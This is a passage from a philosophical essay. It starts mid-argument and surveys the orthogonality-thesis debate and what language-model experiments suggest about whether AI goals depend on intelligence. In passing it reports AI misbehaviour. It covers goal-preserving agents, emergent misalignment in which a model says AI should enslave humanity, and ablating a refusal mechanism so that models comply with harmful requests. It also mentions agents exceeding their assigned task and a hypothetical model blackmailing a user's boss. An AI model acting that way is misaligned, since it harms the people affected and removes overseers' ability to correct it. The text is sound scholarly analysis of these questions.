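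These findings fit the theory, but they also fit a brain that keeps a stable map and emphasizes whatever matters at the moment. The scans of people imagining a desert island, for instance, showed similar patterns in visual areas whatever the goal. Amir and colleagues expect such differences to persist at the level of the senses and movement, and they call their predictions about the brain speculative. One is that the brain will represent the motivational side of two sequences of events differently only if the animal prefers one to the other.

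Amir and colleagues also hope to explain choices that change a person's goals, such as becoming a parent, where it is again unclear whether the old or the new utilities should count. They suggest that a person could judge the new goals by the way of sorting experience that comes with them, for example by whether it is simple enough for her to act on. This standard belongs to neither set of goals, but a simple picture of life with a child seems a weak reason to become a parent.

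The theory merges goals and beliefs less than its language suggests. To work out how probable an experience is, an agent needs to know how it is likely to act (its policy) and what is likely to happen as a result (its model of the environment). For simplicity, Amir and colleagues let learning change only the policy and leave aside how the agent acquired its model. That model is a set of beliefs in the ordinary sense, like the transition function in a Markov decision process, and the theory does not derive it from the agent's goals.

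An agent's goals may well determine which distinctions it draws without determining the probabilities it then assigns. Suppose a woman visits two cafés equally often, and there is a queue at one on 10% of mornings and at the other on 50%. While she wants only coffee, she can treat the two as one kind of place, where she has to queue 30% of the time. That figure is correct for the pair but wrong for each café on its own. When she starts a job and has to be on time, she has a reason to tell the cafés apart. But she can't work out the figures of 10% and 50% from her wish to be on time, so she has to remember the queues at each café or go and look.

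## The dispute over intelligence and final goals, 2012 to 2026

Since 2012, philosophers and AI researchers have argued about whether an agent that gets better at understanding the world must also come to want different things. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis because he pictured intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph.

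Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He thinks an extremely intelligent machine could have a single final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible.

The orthogonality thesis is close to free combination, but it is about which agents could exist rather than which are rational. Bostrom avoids the word "rational" because some philosophers think that certain wants are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pain unless it will come on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Even if this is irrational, the man could be excellent at planning, so the orthogonality thesis could be true even if free combination is false.

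Hume held that belief alone never moves anyone to act. If he was right, nothing that an intelligent agent discovers can give it a new goal by itself. But the orthogonality thesis could also be true if he was wrong, and believing an act to be good does produce some desire to do it. Bostrom points out that the agent might have stronger desires that outweigh that one, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming the belief. Its design might also be so unlike a person's that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

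Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system cannot hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible but hard to build.

### Armstrong's defence

Stuart Armstrong thinks the thesis is false if taken literally, but he defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check. He argued that highly intelligent agents could exist with almost any other goal, but made no claim about how intelligence and goals change over time.

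He starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that has unlimited computing power and learns to maximize whatever reward it receives. Nobody could build AIXI, but we can imagine asking an agent like it to design a machine that could exist in the real world and would pursue the same goal. If the agent would succeed, such a machine is possible. Anyone who thinks no capable machine could have that goal must hold that the agent would fail, and that a whole society would also fail even if it had a million years and every reason to try.

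This shows how much a critic has to deny, but it doesn't prove the critic wrong, because the designer would fail if no such machine could exist. Armstrong's examples from human life are more persuasive. People will fill in forms, walk dogs or bomb villages if someone pays or threatens them enough, and a gun to the head changes what a person works towards without making her less intelligent. A designer could combine the roles of gunman and victim in one machine, with one part that measures progress towards the goal and punishes the other part when there is too little.

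To cover machines far more intelligent than people, Armstrong imagines an oracle, a machine that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Its owner could connect it to a less intelligent machine with some goal, which would ask the oracle about each possible action and choose the one that best achieved the goal. The combined system would pursue that goal with the oracle's foresight. If great intelligence were compatible with only a few goals, nobody could build such an oracle, even though any intelligent planner must be able to predict the results of its actions.

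One weakness is that the less intelligent machine may never think of the best act, and so never ask about it. It could instead ask the oracle to name the best act. But then the oracle has to search for that act, and a critic can doubt that it could search without values of its own.

Armstrong had posted a draft of *General purpose intelligence* online in 2012, and one commenter raised a different doubt. The commenter wondered whether perhaps an agent can't improve itself beyond a certain point without being good at philosophy, and whether anyone good enough at philosophy settles on the same goal. Armstrong replied that he was trying to show only that this was very unlikely. The commenter suggested that philosophers dislike arbitrary aims, and that the best of them might conclude that only pleasure and pain are not arbitrary. Another participant answered that an agent with a definite goal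 has no reason to drop it for being arbitrary, since dropping it would not help to achieve it. That is a good answer for an agent whose goal is already settled, but people are often unsure of their final goals, and philosophy might well change them.

### Possible pairings and likely ones

Bostrom's and Armstrong's main arguments support only the claim that every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible. Some pairings could still be far more common than others. A chart of people's heights and weights also has its axes at right angles, and someone could mark a point anywhere on it, but tall people tend to be heavier.

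Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complained that people worried about AI slide from this modest claim to bolder ones. One is that AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly. Another is that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, which would make a friendly AI extremely unlikely. The *Orthogonality Thesis* entry in the Alignment Forum's online reference work keeps to the modest claim. It says that the space of possible designs contains both machines that make paperclips and machines that are nice, and leaves open which of them people will want to build.

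Bostrom considers some pairings of intelligence and goals more likely than others. He thinks it would be easier to build a machine that wants to count sand than one with human values. In his draft, Armstrong went further and predicted that the thesis would narrow as people learned how AI systems work in practice. He expected that shortly before the first true AI, it would still be possible in theory to build one with any goal, but the likely outcomes would be the goals its designers wanted or a few particular kinds of mistake.

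The claim that any pairing of intelligence and final goal is possible doesn't require separate mechanisms for beliefs and utilities, since Armstrong defends it even for machines that have no distinct part for their utilities. The blog post *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes between being able to design a machine for any goal and having one machine that can switch goals while it runs. A machine that switches goals benefits from separate mechanisms, as the example of the animal leaving its den showed.

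Armstrong sets independent change aside, but Bostrom gives a reason to expect it in some agents. A machine that wants paperclips can foresee that it will make fewer if it stops wanting them, so it has a reason to protect that goal from whatever it learns. He lists exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt the new goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or one that might discard a part of its utility function that takes a lot of storage and is unlikely ever to matter. Identifiability is a separate matter, because a machine could want paperclips for their own sake even if no observer could tell it apart from one that wanted to be paid for making them.

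If all pairings of intelligence and goals were equally likely, an observer could infer nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. This would be true only if intelligence and goals had developed independently across all agents, but they did not develop independently in animals.

### Heylighen's argument

Francis Heylighen, who used the example of the bitter berry, thinks the thesis fails for any intelligence that has to cope with the real world. In the same paper, published in August 2026, Heylighen reasons roughly as follows:

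1. The orthogonality thesis, like classical decision theory, assumes that an agent's knowledge and values are independent.
2. In living things the two evolved together, because both serve survival and growth.
3. Values therefore work as filters that pick out the few relevant things in an agent's surroundings.
4. An agent without such filters would have to examine more possibilities than any computer could.
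5. So any agent that copes with the real world has values built into its intelligence, and the thesis doesn't apply to it.

The fourth step relies on what AI researchers call the frame problem. This was originally a difficulty in logic, identified in the late 1960s. A programmer who wants a machine to reason about moving a cup has to state that the cup will be somewhere else afterwards, and also that its colour, the table and everything else will stay the same, and the list has no natural end. Heylighen uses the term more broadly, for the impossibility of working through every sequence of events that might matter. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns, so there are about 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 different forms,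 and outside games and texts there is no fixed list of moves to count.

People avoid the problem by noticing what matters. A woman crossing the road sees the lorry coming and ignores the pattern of the paving stones. The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke calls this ability "relevance realization". Heylighen agrees with him that any real-world intelligence needs it, however powerful its computer. An agent that tried to finish a neutral description of the world before asking which parts were important would never act.

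Heylighen believes that language models, the programs behind chatbots, get their filters from human writing. They learn to continue a text plausibly, and in what people write, a plausible continuation is usually both true and acceptable. If someone asks a model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will look into machinery and materials. It won't suggest using human flesh, even if that would work, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation.

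An AI that cared only about the number of paperclips would not benefit from these filters. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, and then how its remedies affected one another. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but introduces rust. Heylighen concludes that such a machine is extremely unlikely to become capable enough to threaten humanity.

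### Whether the search needs particular values

The first step describes decision theory fairly, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on it. Armstrong argues for the thesis without assuming that an agent keeps its utilities separate from its knowledge.

The second step is true of animals, but how something evolved doesn't limit what engineers can build. Wings and feathers evolved together in birds, but aircraft have wings without feathers. Heylighen also argues that natural selection did not shape AI and that AI has no drive to survive. If so, we can't infer what goals a machine might have from the history of living things alone, and the argument has to depend on the problem of search.

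The step about filters is partly right, since what an agent wants should influence what it examines. But Heylighen goes further and claims that prediction and valuation are inseparable in practice. The rats that suddenly wanted salt are a counterexample, because the value they placed on salt changed without altering their memory of the lever.

Chess programs are a good test of the fourth step, because they cannot examine 10^88 sequences either. A program typically concentrates on a few promising moves, looks a few turns ahead and estimates how good the resulting position is. If it keeps 3 of the 30 moves at each turn and stops after 4 turns, it examines 3⁴ = 81 sequences instead of 810,000. Its choice of moves and its estimates of positions are filters in Heylighen's sense. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned both filters by playing against itself. It started with the rules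 and one fixed goal, to win.

If the programmers rewarded the same program for losing, it would learn to pick out moves that exposed its own king, and its search could be just as narrow. Heylighen's argument therefore shows that a capable agent needs derived values, which are learned estimates of how much each step helps it towards its final goal, like the value a rat learns to place on pressing a lever. The argument doesn't show that the final goal has to be of any particular kind.

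His figure for written answers can be broken down in the same way. A model that chooses one word at a time scores 10,000 words at each of 500 steps, which makes five million scores instead of 10^2000. Those scores can favour honest letters or fraudulent ones. Even exact planning doesn't always require checking every sequence. Suppose an animal makes sixty moves among ten places, with ten choices at each place. There are 10^60 possible routes, but a modeller who works backwards, as in the example of the den, needs only 60 × 10 × 10 = 6,000 calculations.

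The listed obstacles apply equally to other difficult goals. A doctor who wants to rid a country of malaria can't foresee every hurricane and software bug either. If that made it impossible to pursue paperclips effectively, it would make it impossible to fight malaria effectively too. Bostrom and Armstrong require only that an agent be good at achieving its goal, and people often achieve difficult goals without considering everything that could go wrong.

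A better reply for Heylighen would be that a machine has much less to learn from in the world than in chess, where the rules never change, every game has a clear result, and a program can play millions of games. He points out that rules of thumb for one kind of problem, such as chess strategies, don't obviously carry over to others. Today's language models got their broad sense of what is relevant from people. If people are the only practical source of that sense, a machine that acquires human common sense may also acquire a good deal of human morality.

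This is plausible, but it only concerns which pairings are likely with current methods. A machine that knows what people care about also doesn't necessarily care about the same things, just as a swindler needs to understand well what matters to his victims but doesn't have to share their concerns.

### When better understanding changes the goal

In 2024, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued for the obliqueness thesis, a position between orthogonality and convergence. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 online essay, summarises her point that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that change as they learn and values that learning cannot change.

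One reason is that an agent has to express its goals in terms of its picture of the world, and a more intelligent agent may replace that picture. Suppose a farmer wants above all to please the god who sends the rain, but then she studies the weather and stops believing in the god. A decision theorist could say that pleasing the god has the same utility for her as before but now has a probability of zero. But if she wanted nothing else, she would then have no reason to prefer one act to another. She would more likely come to care about something close to her old goal, such as the harvest or the village festival. Neither Bayes's rule nor her old utilities would determine which new goal she adopted.

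This is a serious objection to independent change, at least for agents like the farmer, but a weaker one to the claim that any pairing is possible. A paperclip maker may learn from physics that wire is mostly empty space, but there will still be paperclips to count, with some doubtful cases. A designer could also choose a goal that doesn't depend on a theory of the world, such as a high reading on a certain instrument.

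The example of the two animals that always chose alike raises another difficulty. If part of an agent's belief can be redescribed as utility, it is hard to say what it means for learning to change only the beliefs. But if the agent stores the two separately, there is a fact about which one changed, even if its choices do not show which.

Taylor's view gives little reason to expect that intelligent machines will turn out well on their own, because goals that change with understanding but don't converge could still become bad for people.

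### Whether competition favours certain goals

The 2026 essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker could exist but argues that competition would not produce one. It follows the philosopher Nick Land, who held that selection turns means into ends. Staying alive, gathering resources and becoming more intelligent help with almost any goal. According to the essay, agents that want these things for their own sake will do better than agents that want paperclips, and the goal most likely to win is intelligence itself. Its author doesn't expect such agents to be kind to people.

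The main reason is that keeping a narrow goal uses resources. As its science improves, the paperclip maker has to keep translating its old idea of a paperclip into new terms, which its rivals don't have to do. Even a small loss is enough to put it far behind if the competition lasts long enough. Suppose that all the agents could grow by 10% in each round, but translation uses up 1% of the paperclip maker's resources every time. It then grows by a factor of 1.089 instead of 1.1. After 100 rounds its rivals are about 2.7 times as large, and after 1,000 rounds they are about 23,000 times as large.

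However, an agent that values intelligence for its own sake also has a disadvantage, because it may go on thinking after thinking has stopped being useful. A paperclip maker that reasons well will put resources into intelligence exactly as far as this helps it make paperclips. The essay's author grants that such an agent can do science "for now", but doubts that this arrangement would survive competition and surprises.

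Rayo and Robson's model of the animal storing fat suggests when this doubt is justified. As the animal's own evidence improves, the best strength for its inherited taste falls, from 1 when the ancestral record supplies half the total reliability to about 0.11 when it supplies a tenth. So the selection pressure to turn means into ends is strongest in agents that cannot work out for themselves what is useful. Greater intelligence should weaken that pressure, but the essay's argument requires the opposite.

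One commenter objected that ants are very successful without being clever, and that a world in which small programs can copy themselves easily might favour huge numbers of simple ones. The author answered that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. The author saw the real crux as the possibility that a machine with a narrow goal gets far enough ahead to prevent all further competition, and replied that staying in control would demand a great deal of intelligence. That may be so, but it doesn't explain why the machine would have to give up its goal.

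The essay also offers human history as evidence. Evolution gave people a taste for status and exploration, and they went on to build rockets and particle accelerators. This shows that goals can broaden as knowledge grows. But people start with many goals, and no designer was trying to keep them fixed. The author lists results that would count against the argument, including capable AI models that keep exactly the goals they were trained on while their beliefs about the world change.

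### Evidence from language models

Developers train a language model in stages, which makes it possible to see how far its knowledge and values depend on each other. Heylighen explains that a model gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict human writing, and that its developers then train it to behave as they want, using people's judgements of its answers. He reports studies in which models that reason better also give better answers to moral questions. The companies that made these models were trying to improve both ability and something like good values, which could explain the correlation. A model can also know which answer people will approve of without being disposed to act on it.

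The best evidence that a model's values are entangled came from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Training on a narrow task had changed the model's behaviour broadly, which would be surprising if each of its values were stored separately.

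The same experiment also counts against the idea that knowledge determines values. When the requests in the training examples explained that the flawed code was for a class on computer security, the model did not become malicious. Both versions started with what GPT-4o had learned from human writing, and both practised writing the same kind of code, so the same knowledge could support very different tendencies. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues had found something similar in a range of openly available models. When they blocked one pattern of internal activity, the models began to comply with harmful requests they used to refuse, but their scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. Refusing requests is only one disposition, though, and it may not amount to a final goal.

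These results suggest that a model's values are more closely connected with one another than with its knowledge. They fit both Taylor's picture of agents that don't divide neatly into beliefs and utilities and the claim that a capable system can have bad aims. They are hard to reconcile with Heylighen's view that models trained on human writing will choose only conventionally acceptable steps because unethical ones are too improbable to occur. Human writing includes crime novels, propaganda and fraudulent emails as well as advice that most readers would approve of. In August 2026 the research organisation METR also reported on AI agents that had gone well beyond their assigned task, contrary to what Heylighen expects.

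Heylighen accepts that AI can be dangerous. He wants developers to train models to refuse when a terrorist asks how to make a bomb, and he worries that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material with which to blackmail the user's boss. He also warns that machines able to copy themselves and vary might evolve aims that conflict with human ones. In each case, a capable system works towards something harmful, so his own warnings imply that intelligence can serve such ends.
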